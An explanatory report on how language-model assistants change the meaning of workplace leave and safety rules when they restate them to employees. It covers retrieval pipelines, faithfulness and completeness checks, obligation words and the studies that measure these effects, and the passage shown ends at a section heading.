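# Paraphrase drift: how language models change the meaning of workplace rules when they restate them to employees

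## Workplace rules and how an assistant answers from them

Many employers now let staff ask a language model, a program that generates text from patterns in very large amounts of writing, about leave, benefits, expenses and procedures. The model usually restates the employer's rule in other words rather than quoting it, and small differences in the restatement can change what the rule requires, permits or grants. Paraphrase drift is a change of this kind, whether a person or a program restates the rule.

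Managers and HR officers restate rules too, but language models change whether anyone can check the wording beforehand. DLUHC (2023), then the UK government department for housing, explained while building its own HR chatbot that older chatbots mostly picked out key words in a question and returned the closest answer from a pre-written list. An HR team could read such a list once and correct it. A language model composes its answer when the question arrives, so the employee is normally the first person to read it.

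Employers already use such tools. Beth Russell, the UK Treasury's second permanent secretary, told MPs in February 2026 that the department had an HR chatbot (Markson, *Treasury aiming to reduce micromanagement of departments*, 2026). *Introducing Ask DBT* (Revell, 2026) describes an assistant that the UK Department for Business and Trade built over its own intranet. More than 30% of the trial group used it, and it answered 61% of queries immediately, but Revell gives no figure for how often the answers were right. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more on quality. It describes a month-long trial of an assistant with 55 staff at Bloomberg, the financial data company, who asked it about 4,000 questions, some of them about internal policy. A revised version then served more than 200 staff for five months.

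*AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), a study of German companies, describes a large software company that gave routine HR tasks to a chatbot and laid off the people who had done them. Employees there who doubt the chatbot's answer have fewer colleagues to ask. In the study's survey, 183 of the 410 people who gave valid responses said they used AI tools informally, whatever their employer's policy, so some staff presumably take workplace questions to general chatbots that have no access to the employer's documents.

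### What employees ask

The fullest list of real questions, now a few years old, comes from *Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* by Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues (2024). They built an HR chatbot with the software company SAP, using about 41,000 questions that staff had typed into earlier versions and about 48,000 that HR experts had prepared. Of the ten most common questions, most were about how to find or change something, such as where to view a payslip, how to see remaining leave or how to change an approver. Four were about what the employee may do or is owed: whether maternity leave is paid, whether the company gives sick pay, whether someone who falls ill on holiday gets those days back, and whether an employee can withdraw a request for leave.

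A slightly imprecise answer to a question about payslips wastes a few minutes. Imprecision matters more for the four questions above, because the answer can depend on a condition (a requirement that must be met before a rule applies) or an exception (a case excluded from a rule that would otherwise cover it). These can vary by country. In one sample from the SAP data, an employee asks how to apply for half a day's holiday, and the answer is that people in the employee's country can take only full days.

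Other employers list similar questions. The Central Digital and Data Office's *Ask Ops Chatbot*, a December 2024 UK government record of a prototype for 265 staff, lists expected questions about leave entitlement, shared parental leave, working from abroad and meal expenses. It also includes questions that need a calculation, such as how much leave is due to someone with seven years' service and a six-month career break. Revell mentions IT kit, travel and expenses. None of these accounts includes an example question about a safety procedure, so most of the argument about safety rules has to rest on evidence from other sources.

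### Which document settles the question

Several documents can be relevant to one workplace question, but they do not have equal authority. The authoritative text is the one whose wording determines the rule.

Legislation takes precedence over an employer's own rules, but mostly by setting a minimum. The US regulations on family and medical leave, in eCFR's *Effect of Other Laws, Employer Practices, and Collective Bargaining Agreements*, require an employer to honour any plan of its own that is more generous than the federal Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA), and bar any plan from reducing the rights in the Act. Greater leave rights under state law also stand. The employee therefore often gets the more generous of two rules, rather than both added together. If a state grants 16 weeks over two years and the Act grants 12 weeks a year, an employee with a serious health condition can take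 16 weeks in one year and 12 in the next, but not 28 weeks in one year.

Above that floor, the employer's formal documents govern. The authoritative text for a pension or health cover is the benefit plan, and for leave it is normally the leave policy. Staff also receive a shorter summary that restates the benefit plan, but the US Supreme Court held in 2011 that such summaries "do not themselves constitute the terms of the plan" (quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *CIGNA Wins Big in Supreme Court*, 2011).

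A handbook's authority is harder to determine. Where a handbook abridges a fuller policy, the policy prevails. On smaller matters, such as uniforms, the handbook may be the only text, because a company is unlikely to keep a longer document about them. Cheung (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, took test questions from the staff handbook of Lane Crawford, a Hong Kong retailer. That handbook covers probation, salary and leave, but also uniforms, media requests and bringing personal devices to work.

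A written safety procedure is usually the authoritative text for the machine or task it covers, and safety law sets the minimum requirements it must meet. The laminated card on the machine and the induction slides restate the procedure.

Because of this ranking, this report distinguishes between faithful and correct answers. An answer is faithful if it agrees with its source text, and correct if it states what the employee is entitled or obliged to do. For example, a pregnant employee in the United States with 11 months' service might ask about leave. The answer "You need 12 months" is faithful to the FMLA's service requirement. It may not be correct as an answer about leave, because under a separate anti-discrimination law the employer cannot refuse maternity leave if it normally gives short-term disability benefits to other staff with the same length of service.

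An employer's own documents can also conflict. The Central Digital and Data Office loaded 1,101 files from two intranets, its own and that of its parent department, the Cabinet Office. Its developers had to instruct the model on how to handle cases where the office's policy supersedes the parent's, where two pieces of guidance conflict, and where documents date from different years. Such instructions are needed because a search for similar text does not identify which document prevails.

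### Two example rules

Two invented rules will serve as examples from here on. The first is a leave rule:

> An employee with 12 months' continuous service may take up to 16 weeks' parental leave, the first 10 at full pay, if written notice is given at least 28 days before. Agency workers are not eligible. HR may waive the notice period if the child arrives early.

The second is a safety rule:

> Do not open the guard until the supply has been isolated, locked off and tested dead.

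Isolating the supply means disconnecting the machine from its power. Locking off means padlocking the switch so that nobody can reconnect the power, and testing dead means checking with an instrument that no voltage remains.

### From document to answer

Most workplace assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes its public chatbot similarly, as semantic search combined with generative AI. This shared design is one reason evidence from public guidance can be applied, with some care, to workplaces.

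Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, often called chunks, and converts each into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Splitting can separate a rule from its exceptions. If the split falls after the first sentence of the leave rule, the passage about 16 weeks no longer contains the exclusion of agency workers. Afzal and colleagues avoided this by keeping each HR article whole, but the articles were so long that the model was given only one per question.

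The software also converts each question to an embedding and searches for the passages closest to it in meaning. Similarity in meaning is a reasonable guide to a passage's topic but a poor guide to its legal effect. The question "How much parental leave can I take?" is close in meaning to the sentence about 16 weeks. A sentence about agency workers in a separate passage mentions neither parents nor leave, so the search may miss it even if it affects the answer.

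Ranking then determines which candidates reach the model. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025), which concerns website privacy policies rather than workplace rules, describes a system that passed on at most four passages, each above a minimum similarity score. This step often failed in the SAP chatbot, which searched roughly 50,000 HR articles. Many were near-copies that differed by a few words, or by a whole section, depending on region or job role. Filters for country, region and employment status were meant to remove articles that did not apply to the person asking, but the better of two search methods still ranked the right article first for only 22% of test questions, and the other for 11%.

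An HR expert still gave GPT-4's answers an average of 4.41 out of 5 for truthfulness, over 100 samples. Afzal and colleagues attribute the low retrieval scores to the near-copies, which often held enough to answer the question, and suggest that the model's own reasoning and knowledge made up for the wrong articles being retrieved. The second explanation should worry an HR department at least as much as it reassures it, because an answer from general knowledge can be sensible, and score well with one reader, without being this employer's rule. The models in that study are long out of date, but a newer model would not remove the near-copies from the employer's files.

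Up to this point the software has only selected text. Parts of the rule may be missing, but the rest is still in the employer's words. Next, the model receives the question, the chosen passages and a set of standing instructions called a prompt, and writes an answer that replaces the employer's wording with its own. Better searching does not prevent this. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering over AI policy documents, states the general point in its title.

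Prompts often instruct the model to keep answers short. SAP's prompt set a limit of fewer than 150 words, told the model twice to be concise or brief, and warned against too much irrelevant information. One prompt in the AI policy study specified three to five sentences. These instructions are sensible if staff are to read the answer, but they leave the model to decide which clauses of a rule are irrelevant, usually without knowing the employee's length of service or type of contract.

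To measure how much the wording changes, Kabra and colleagues compared answers to about 500 questions from the Bloomberg pilot with the documents those answers cited. With ordinary prompting and the larger of two open models, 89% of the words in the answers also occurred in the cited document, but only 44% of the five-word sequences did. Some of that gap comes from citations to the wrong document, and plenty of rewording is harmless, so the 44% figure is weak evidence of how often a rule changed. It does show that such a system normally restates text rather than copying it. In response, Kabra and colleagues built a pipeline that keeps almost entirely to copied text, as verbatim systems do.

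Employees may not be able to tell whether they are getting a quotation or a summary. The Central Digital and Data Office says in one place that its prototype gives staff information quoted directly from guidance, and in another that the model summarises what it finds into a user-friendly format.

Last, the system adds links to its sources. These don't change the answer's wording, but they let the employee check it. HM Treasury's *HERMeS*, a June 2025 record of a document assistant used by about 20 to 30 staff a week, requires a person to validate the generated text against the source documents. The check works only if the link leads to text that supports the answer. In the Bloomberg pilot, some answers gave web addresses that were not among the documents found, and others cited a real document that did not contain the matching text. In the later test with ordinary prompting, 18% of the larger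 model's answers and 31% of the smaller one's included at least one address from outside the search results.

### A readable answer that misleads

Suppose an employee with 11 months' service asks how much parental leave they can take, and the search has worked perfectly, so that the model has the whole leave rule in front of it. A plausible answer would be:

> You can take up to 16 weeks' parental leave, and the first 10 weeks are at full pay. You need to give written notice at least 28 days before your leave starts. If your baby arrives early, HR may waive the notice period.

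The assistant's three-sentence answer is clear, friendly and well under 150 words. It gives the right figures and keeps the discretion about early births, but it drops the service requirement by changing "an employee with 12 months' continuous service" to "you". An answer is complete if it includes every condition and exception that could change the outcome for the person asking. This one is complete for a colleague with three years' service, but not for the employee with 11 months, who doesn't meet the missing requirement.

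The omission is also easy to correct for, if the employee knows about it. Someone who gives 28 days' notice at exactly 11 months will usually start leave a few days short of a year. If the employer counts service on the first day of leave, starting the following week would secure all 16 weeks. SAP's prompt told the model to mention when an answer applied only to particular labs, countries or companies, so its designers had seen the danger of dropped conditions, but they did not include length of service.

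Automatic checks are worse at catching errors of this sort than gross ones. Cheung wrote a correct, a wrong and a partly correct answer to each of his handbook questions. A partly correct answer might give the right opening hours but the wrong days. He then tested how well several checking methods, most of them using small language models, picked out the correct answers. He measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of correct answers a method finds with the share of its picks that are right, and has a maximum of 1. Every method scored at least 0.89 against wholly wrong answers, but the best scored only 0.81 against partly correct ones. Cheung's partly correct answers each contained a false statement that a checker could find. But the rule closely supports each sentence of the leave answer above, so a checker that compares the sentences with the rule one at a time, without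 knowing how long the employee has worked there, would probably pass all three.

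## When a restatement means the same as the rule

As the leave answer above illustrates, close wording is not enough to show that a restatement means the same as the rule.

### What counts as drift

A wrong answer counts as paraphrase drift only if the model had the relevant text and its restatement changed the rule's effect. Other faults can produce equally wrong answers, but they need different fixes.

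Suppose the intranet still holds last year's policy, which gave 12 weeks' parental leave, and the assistant reports 12 weeks. The source is outdated and the page should be deleted, but the restatement has not drifted. If the assistant finds the adoption policy by mistake and restates it accurately, the fault is in the search. The search is also at fault if the software split the leave rule and the part excluding agency workers never reached the model. If the model received the exclusion and left it out, the omission is drift, even though the employee reads the same words in both cases. An auditor needs a record of the passages that reached the model to distinguish the two.

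Invention is harder to separate from drift. A £500 baby grant that appears nowhere in the policy is an invention, while changing 28 days' notice to 21 is drift because the policy does contain a notice period. Some cases fall between the two. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), for example, used ChatGPT to turn EU data protection law into explicit logical rules, and ChatGPT described certain legal obligations as lacking "an EU legal mandate", a phrase that is not in the source text. Invented words that alter how an existing rule applies are best counted as drift, since they change the position of someone who follows that rule.

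### Faithful, correct and complete

An answer can be faithful, correct or complete without being either of the other two. In the table below, an employee asks how parental leave works. The employee has three years' service and has not yet given notice. The leave rule is the authoritative text, but the search does not always find it.

| What the search found | The assistant's answer | Faithful | Correct | Complete |
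|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's summary: "Staff may take 12 weeks' parental leave." | "You may take 12 weeks' parental leave." | Yes | No | No |
| Last year's summary, with 8 weeks at full pay | "The first 10 weeks of parental leave are at full pay." | No | Yes | No |
| The current leave rule | "With 12 months' continuous service and 28 days' written notice, you may take up to 18 weeks' parental leave, the first 10 at full pay. Agency workers are not eligible. HR may waive the notice period if the child arrives early." | No | No | Yes |

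The answer about 10 weeks is right by luck. The answer about 18 weeks is probably the most persuasive, because it includes every condition and exception and gets only the main figure wrong.

Evaluation software often scores faithfulness and correctness separately. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split an answer into single statements. It measures faithfulness as precision, the share of the answer's statements that the retrieved passage supports, and correctness as recall, the share of a reference answer's statements that also appear in the assistant's answer.

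The misleading leave answer shows how far the two scores can diverge. It contains four facts: 16 weeks of leave, 10 of them at full pay, 28 days' written notice, and HR's power to waive the notice period. A checker that finds all four in the rule gives the answer a precision of 4/4, a perfect score for faithfulness. But the answer omits two other facts in the rule, the service requirement and the exclusion of agency workers, so its recall against the whole rule is 4/6. An employer that monitors only faithfulness would miss these omissions.

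### Five kinds of answer

Answers also differ in how far they may depart from the source. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines five kinds of answer by the logical relation between each sentence of the answer, u, and the set of source quotations cited for it, Q. The notation Q ⇒ u means that u must be true if Q is, and Q ⇔ u means that each follows from the other. The examples restate the notice clause of the leave rule.

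| Kind | Formal relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Q holds a single quotation q, and u = q | written notice is given at least 28 days before |
| Quoted | Q ⇔ u, and u contains every quotation in quotation marks | The policy requires that "written notice is given at least 28 days before". |
| Paraphrased | Q ⇔ u | You must give notice in writing no later than 28 days before the leave starts. |
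| Entailed | Q ⇒ u | You must give notice in writing. |
| Abstractive | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u; u may also contain uncited claims | You must give notice in writing, and most managers like to hear about it informally first. |

A verbatim answer is extractive, meaning it consists of passages copied exactly from the authoritative text. A quoted answer adds a gloss, which is the model's own wording around the quotation. A paraphrased answer may change every word but must convey exactly the same information, while an entailed answer may leave information out.

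According to Worledge and colleagues, most earlier research on answers with citations aimed for entailed answers. They knew of no question-answering system built to produce true paraphrases. They suspect that commercial AI search engines produce entailed or abstractive answers, though the companies do not publish how their systems work. An assistant that "paraphrases" company policy may therefore follow a looser standard than the word suggests.

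Even the strict standard can miss omissions when applied to rules, because the formula compares a sentence only with the quotations cited for it. A perfect paraphrase of the leave rule's first sentence would meet the standard even though it omits the agency workers mentioned in the second. A restatement for an employee therefore has to be compared with the whole rule.

### Why entailment is too weak a test

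Entailment means that one statement must be true if another is. Worledge and colleagues explain their notation with the example of the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon. Entailment works well enough there because leaving out further detail does no harm, but in a rule the details decide who gets what.

A restatement can follow from a rule and still leave out part of it. "You may need to give notice" follows from the leave rule, because employees who want the leave normally have to give notice and HR can waive the notice period after an early birth. But it omits the 28 days and the requirement to give notice in writing. An employee who mentions the leave to a manager two weeks ahead has done what the sentence suggests but has not met the rule. "Isolate the supply before you open the guard" also follows from the safety rule, which requires isolating, locking off and testing. A checker that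 looks only for entailment should pass that sentence even though it omits two of the three steps.

Dropping the service condition is a different logical error. Write S for 12 months' service, N for proper notice and L for the right to leave. Leaving aside agency workers and early births, the rule has this form:

> If S and N, then L.

The misleading answer has this form:

> If N, then L.

That is a stronger claim than the rule makes, because it promises leave to people without the required service. It is false for an employee with 11 months. Deleting words from the duty or benefit makes a rule weaker by leaving the reader with less information, while deleting words from the conditions makes it stronger by promising something to more people.

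An entailment test can in principle catch a restatement that promises more than the rule does, but it can never catch one that leaves too much out. In practice, it may also miss the excessive promise if the checker takes "you" to mean an employee who qualifies.

The logical remedy is to require that the rule and the restatement entail each other. In *Policy Central*, Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026) use software to compare sections of one US police department's written procedures and label two sections redundant when each entails the other. They also use a deletion test, under which an editor must be able to remove one of the sections and lose nothing. The same test suits an assistant's answer, which states the same rule as the leave policy if HR could delete the policy and keep only the answer without changing anyone's rights or duties.

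### Comparing outcomes

A restatement means the same as the rule if both would produce the same outcome for any employee, whatever their circumstances. This test is more practical than judging logical equivalence by eye, which few people can do. To show that a restatement has drifted, a reviewer needs to find only one employee whose outcome would differ.

"Four weeks' notice" means the same as "28 days' notice". "A month's notice" changes the rule, because someone who gives 29 days' notice of leave starting on 1 August meets the rule but not the restatement. "A year's service" also differs from "12 months' continuous service" if it would include someone who worked two separate spells of six months.

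Replacing a word with its everyday synonym can change a rule if the law defines the two words differently. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) notes that in Quebec law an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle may also move by human force. If a parking rule for automobiles were restated as a rule for vehicles, it would also cover cyclists.

Computer scientists use a formal version of this test for access control policies, the rules that determine who may open a file or use a system. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (2026) defines a policy's meaning as all the combinations of conditions under which it permits a request, and uses this definition to show that two differently written policies are equivalent. One of them permits requests under two rules and excludes some of those cases under a third, much as a leave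 policy excludes agency workers.

The same method works on the leave rule. Leaving early births aside, the rule depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the employee has 12 months' service, whether they gave proper notice, and whether they are an agency worker. Of the eight possible combinations, the rule grants leave in one. The misleading answer mentions only notice, so it would grant leave in four. The outcome differs for three kinds of employee who gave proper notice: agency workers with 12 months' service, agency workers without it, and direct employees without it.

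The test must specify how to treat cases that the rule decides but the restatement leaves open. For example, "You may need to give notice" does not tell an employee whether 14 days is enough, although the rule does. Such an omission should count as a difference, because otherwise the test would be as weak as one-way entailment.

Whether a restatement means the same as the rule also depends on who it is for. A notice on the staff intranet has to match the rule for everyone, while an answer to one person has to match it for all the circumstances that person might be in, given what the assistant knows. For example, if the assistant can see from the payroll record that the employee has three years' service, it can safely leave out the service condition, but if it can't see this, it has to include the condition.

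A fluent restatement can still differ in meaning from the rule. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) found that language models explained access policies fluently but could not reason precisely about what the policies allowed, even when working from their own explanations. Their tool calculates which requests a policy allows and rejects any description that departs too far from the result. With it, people reviewing policy changes raised their accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%. Employers cannot simply adopt the tool for leave policies, which are rarely written in a form that a computer can calculate with.

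### Vague terms and discretion

Comparing outcomes is harder when the rule does not fix them. Suppose the leave rule required "reasonable notice". Two HR officers could treat the same employee differently and both be following the rule. A restatement that required "at least two weeks" would change the rule by deciding cases it leaves open, even if most officers would accept two weeks. It is therefore better to compare the range of outcomes that each text allows. Even this comparison may not settle whether "adequate notice" means the same as "reasonable notice". The two probably allow the same range, but nobody could prove it by listing employees.

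A restatement can also turn something HR may grant into something the employee is entitled to. The leave rule lets HR waive the notice period if the child arrives early. An assistant might restate this as "If your baby arrives early, you don't need to give 28 days' notice". If HR has always agreed to waive the notice period, no past employee would have fared differently under the restatement. The test can therefore detect the change only if "entitled" and "HR decides" count as different outcomes, whatever HR usually decides.

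Models do make this kind of change. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?*, ChatGPT restated a rule about when a person's consent to the use of their data is freely given. One relevant factor is whether a company makes a service depend on consent that the contract does not need. Such consent can still be freely given in some cases, but ChatGPT wrote that it is not, which turned a factor to be weighed into a rule that decides the matter.

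Some benchmarks don't count such changes. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests whether models can find altered terms in contracts. Under its guide, annotators should not count a change as a contradiction if it only makes the language more discretionary or subjective, and should answer "no" when in doubt. That may suit a search for plainly unlawful clauses, but an employee whose entitlement has become discretionary would want the change counted.

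A checklist can direct attention to points that a search for different outcomes may overlook. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied rewritten safety policies for AI systems. They accepted a rewrite as equivalent only if three annotators agreed that it preserved six things:

- deontic force, meaning whether a sentence obliges, forbids, permits or merely recommends
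- the range of behaviour covered
- the exceptions
- who has to justify or prove something
- the default decision when the facts are uncertain
- how serious something must be before the rule applies

The fourth and fifth items matter at work when, for example, an employee cannot prove that a notice email arrived.

The checklist still depends on careful readers. One of Weng and colleagues' examples of an equivalent rewrite changes "private information" to "confidential data" and "verified authorization" to "confirmed consent". In many workplaces these terms mean different things. A colleague's home address is private even if nobody has marked it confidential, and a manager may authorise a disclosure to which the colleague never consented.

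### How far experts agree

The most direct way to check whether a restatement means the same as the rule is to ask people with legal training. Beauchemin and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms. Five law students scored how well each simplification preserved the legal meaning, which the researchers defined as conveying the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. Insurance clauses resemble the terms of a benefit plan, though they are not workplace rules.

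Each student first placed a simplification in one of three bands: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). Starting from the top of the band, they took off a point for every error, of which there were four types:

- hallucination, a fact that is not in the original
- omission, an essential fact left out, such as a maximum amount of cover
- inconsistency, the use of different words for one legal term
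- confusion, a mismatch between the two texts, such as a different duty to report a claim

A weakness in the treatment of inconsistency is that a simplification can change "automobile" to "vehicle" throughout without counting as inconsistent, although the two words have different legal meanings. A student could still mark the passage down by choosing a lower band.

The students gave the same score only about 26% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.10. They agreed much more on the type of clause they were reading, with an alpha of 0.55. Three of them gave more perfect scores, while the other two chose "off-track" more often. All of them read the passages in isolation and had at most five minutes for each. Beauchemin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of legal interpretation. It may also come from the question,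 since a score out of ten leaves each reader to decide how much a missing limit matters.

Other ways of asking whether a rewrite is equivalent also have problems. In the Weng study, all three annotators approved 97% of the supposedly equivalent rewrites at the first attempt. High agreement is easy to reach when so few rewrites are rejected, so the researchers declined to report a chance-corrected figure. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked seven people whether a rewritten rule had substantially changed in meaning. A rewrite could pass even if three of the seven said it had. For a leave policy, three such objections would be a good reason to withdraw the wording.

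No comparable study has asked HR specialists to judge restatements of their own employer's rules.

### Automatic checks

An assistant that answers thousands of questions needs software to do most of the checking, and that software can be no more reliable than the human judgements it is based on. Beauchemin and colleagues trained a small French language model, JUDGEBERT, to predict the students' average score. Its predictions correlated with that average at 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. The best existing measure, BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, reached 0.46 and scored simplifications higher than the students did in 82% of cases. A second version of JUDGEBERT reached 0.97, but on a test that included easy cases, where the two sentences were either identical or unrelated. BERTScore rose to 0.94 on the same test, so the easy cases account for much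 of the gain.

Entailment classifiers are models trained to label one text as following from another, contradicting it, or neither. Baker and colleagues tested one on 302 pairs of passages from the police procedures. It found 65% of the conflicts, such as two hours' annual training in one document and four in another, but none of the 57 redundant pairs. Since 33 of those pairs were identical, it probably missed them more because its labels fit the task poorly than because it couldn't recognize equivalent text. Llama 3.3 70B, a general language model given a four-line prompt, found 95% of the redundant pairs and 88% of the conflicts. These results are unusually relevant because they concern real rules for staff, but models supplied most of the labels, people checked only the disputed ones, and there is no figure for agreement with experts.

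Cheung's handbook study also used real staff rules. In its best method, two small models each estimated the probability that a sentence was right, given the question and the handbook passage. The system averaged the two models' scores for each sentence, then combined the sentence scores using a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low values. Three sentences scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of about 0.25, so one bad sentence can make the whole answer fail. On partly correct answers, this worked better than using only the lowest sentence score or only the highest, which can hide an error. Cheung chose the pass mark that gave the best result on the test data, so performance in use would probably be lower. Cheung does not report whether HR staff agreed with the labels.

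Many developers now use a larger language model as a judge. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on clinical notes written from recorded consultations. They paired notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Across eight designs, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it left something out. Guessing would give 0.5. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not solve the problem.

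Changing the task helped more. When the software first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, it flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure raised these figures to 37% and 6%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions. Workplace rules may be easier to check, because the leave rule has six facts to look for, while Fox and colleagues worked with about 25 to 33 core facts per consultation. Nobody has tested this on a leave policy.

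Judges' verdicts can also depend on the wording of the rule itself. Weng and colleagues gave models a safety policy and asked whether an AI system's behaviour complied with it. Moving the exceptions to the front, without changing the policy's meaning, altered 9.1% of one model's verdicts beyond its normal variation. A newer, larger model showed no change beyond its normal variation.

Software can also translate a policy into formal logic and check answers by proof. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial system from Amazon that does this. The system translates each statement several times and compares the translations, and its approvals are reliable more than 99% of the time. But approval means only that a statement follows from the policy. "You may need to give notice" does follow, so a checker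 of this kind should approve it. To find the missing 28 days, the software would also have to test whether the answer entails each clause of the rule.

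## Changes to duties, permissions and the order of steps

Whether a rule requires, permits or forbids something often depends on one short word. A restatement that replaces "must" with "should" can change what staff have to do, even if it keeps every figure in the rule.

### What the words mean

*ReqSeek* (2026), a paper on finding requirements in technical documents, summarises how the international engineering standard ISO 29148 defines these words. "Shall" marks a mandatory requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission or option, and "will" a fact, a future event or an intention.

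HR policies rarely define their verbs, and most of the common ones have more than one meaning:

- "Must" obliges, but it can also express a conclusion, as in "she must be on leave".
- "Should" recommends, though many managers use it as a polite order.
- "May" permits, but it can also mean "might".
- "Need to" usually describes what someone has to do to get a result. It suits the notice clause of the leave rule, since nobody has a duty to give notice unless they want the leave.
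- "Cannot" either forbids something or reports that it is impossible. A technician who reads "you cannot open the guard" might take it to mean that a mechanism holds the guard shut.

In deontic logic, the formal study of duties and permissions, O(p) means that p is a duty, F(p) that p is prohibited, and P(p) that p is permitted. F(p) is the same as O(not p), and P(p) holds whenever F(p) does not. A duty normally implies a permission, so someone who must lock off the supply may also do so. Changing "must" to "may" therefore produces a statement that follows from the rule, and a one-way entailment test passes it even though the duty is gone. Changing "may" to "must" adds a duty that does not follow from the rule, so the same test should catch it.

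### Four substitutions

The table makes four small changes to the leave rule and the safety rule.

| Rule | Restatement | Change in force | Who gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may take up to 16 weeks' parental leave" | "may request up to 16 weeks' parental leave" | A right becomes a request | The employee loses a right, and the manager gains a power to refuse |
| "if written notice is given at least 28 days before" | "You should give written notice at least 28 days before" | A condition becomes advice | The employee gains leave without notice, and the employer loses its 28 days' warning |
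| "Agency workers are not eligible" | "Agency workers may not be eligible" | An exclusion becomes a possibility | Agency workers gain a chance of leave |
| "Do not open the guard until the supply has been isolated, locked off and tested dead" | "You should isolate, lock off and test the supply before opening the guard" | A prohibition becomes a recommendation | The technician gains permission to skip steps and loses protection from the machine |

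A restatement that makes a rule sound more generous gives employees no new rights, because the authoritative text still governs. An employee who treats the notice requirement as optional and gives two weeks' notice may not get the leave. But employees can lose a benefit when a restatement makes the rule sound stricter, since someone who believes a manager can refuse the leave may never apply for it.

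Many substitutions are harmless. For an employee who wants the leave, "you must give notice", "you have to give notice" and "you need to give notice" all mean the same thing.

### How often models use words of obligation

Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, compared how often models and people use seven expressions of obligation: "must", "should", "ought to", "need to", "have to", "has to" and "had to". Their three main collections were:

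- short narratives drawn from New York Times articles, with GPT-4o versions written from the same prompts
- answers to questions, some by human experts and some by ChatGPT
- 150 stories by Reddit users, with GPT-4o stories written from the same prompts

Models used these expressions less often than people did in all three sets of texts. Per 10,000 words, the rates were 9.9 for models against 13.5 for people in the narratives, 21.8 against 29.2 in the answers, and 7.6 against 25.7 in the stories. In a further test on school essays, GPT-4o's rate was 25.3 and the students' was 52.9.

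The pattern for individual words was less uniform. These rates, again per 10,000 words, are averages over the narratives and the answers, and include two negative forms that Hart and colleagues counted separately:

| Expression | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| have to | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| should | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| has to | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| had to | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| need to | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| must | 3.4 | 2.5 |
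| can't | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| cannot | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Models used "must", "need to" and "cannot" slightly more than people did, and the conversational forms much less. Hart and colleagues attribute this to the formal writing in the models' training data. But the preference for "must" and "need to" depends on the type of text, since GPT-4o and Claude both used them less than people did in the stories.

Of the genres studied, personal advice is probably the closest to an HR question. In the two parts of an existing collection of advice and moral judgements, people used 47.9 and 51.0 obligation expressions per 10,000 words, while eleven models used between 13.0 and 33.5.

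None of this shows that models soften rules when restating them, because the models were writing freely and there was no original rule to soften. The count also misses duties expressed in other ways. "Do not open the guard" contains none of the seven expressions, and neither does the leave rule, so a low count could mean that a model tends to use direct commands instead. If the pattern carried over to restatements, the most visible change would be from "have to" to "need to", which seldom changes a duty.

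### How models read words of obligation

A model may also misjudge how binding a rule is before it writes anything. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, gave models sentences with and without words such as "must" and asked whether each expressed an obligation. One set described everyday situations that carry no duty, and the other described real duties, such as a father updating his children's emergency contact details at school.

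Adding an obligation word to everyday sentences raised the share labelled as obligations from 2% to 98% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 86% for Llama 3.1 70B. The words influenced people too, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, people's average score for everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

The opposite error, missing a real duty, may matter more for workplace rules. When real duties were stated without an obligation word, people scored them 3.11 on average and GPT-4o scored them 0.30. The leave rule states its notice requirement this way, with "if written notice is given". The models also treated "must" and "should" similarly. On average, they labeled 86% of everyday sentences with "must" as obligations, and 79% of those with "should". They might well restate a recommendation as a duty.

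Some of these labels are defensible, since "You must take an umbrella" does express an obligation, whether or not anyone is really obliged to take one. When Park and colleagues asked more strictly whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models labelled almost none of the everyday sentences as obligations, with or without the added words. Obligation words also had no consistent effect in 110 scenarios where someone was unable to fulfil a duty. Adding four worked examples with reasons to the prompt reduced the bias, cutting the average share of everyday sentences labelled as obligations from 88% to 28%.

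Writing "MUST" and "SHOULD" in capitals, as internet standards do, may not be enough to prevent misreadings. *One Step at a Time* (2026) found that adding these keywords alone made almost no difference, although it tested models that carry out operating procedures rather than explain them to staff. A fuller rewrite, which also specified the tool for each step, the decision thresholds and how to handle unusual cases, raised one model's success rate from 61% to 83%.

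### Turning legal text into logic

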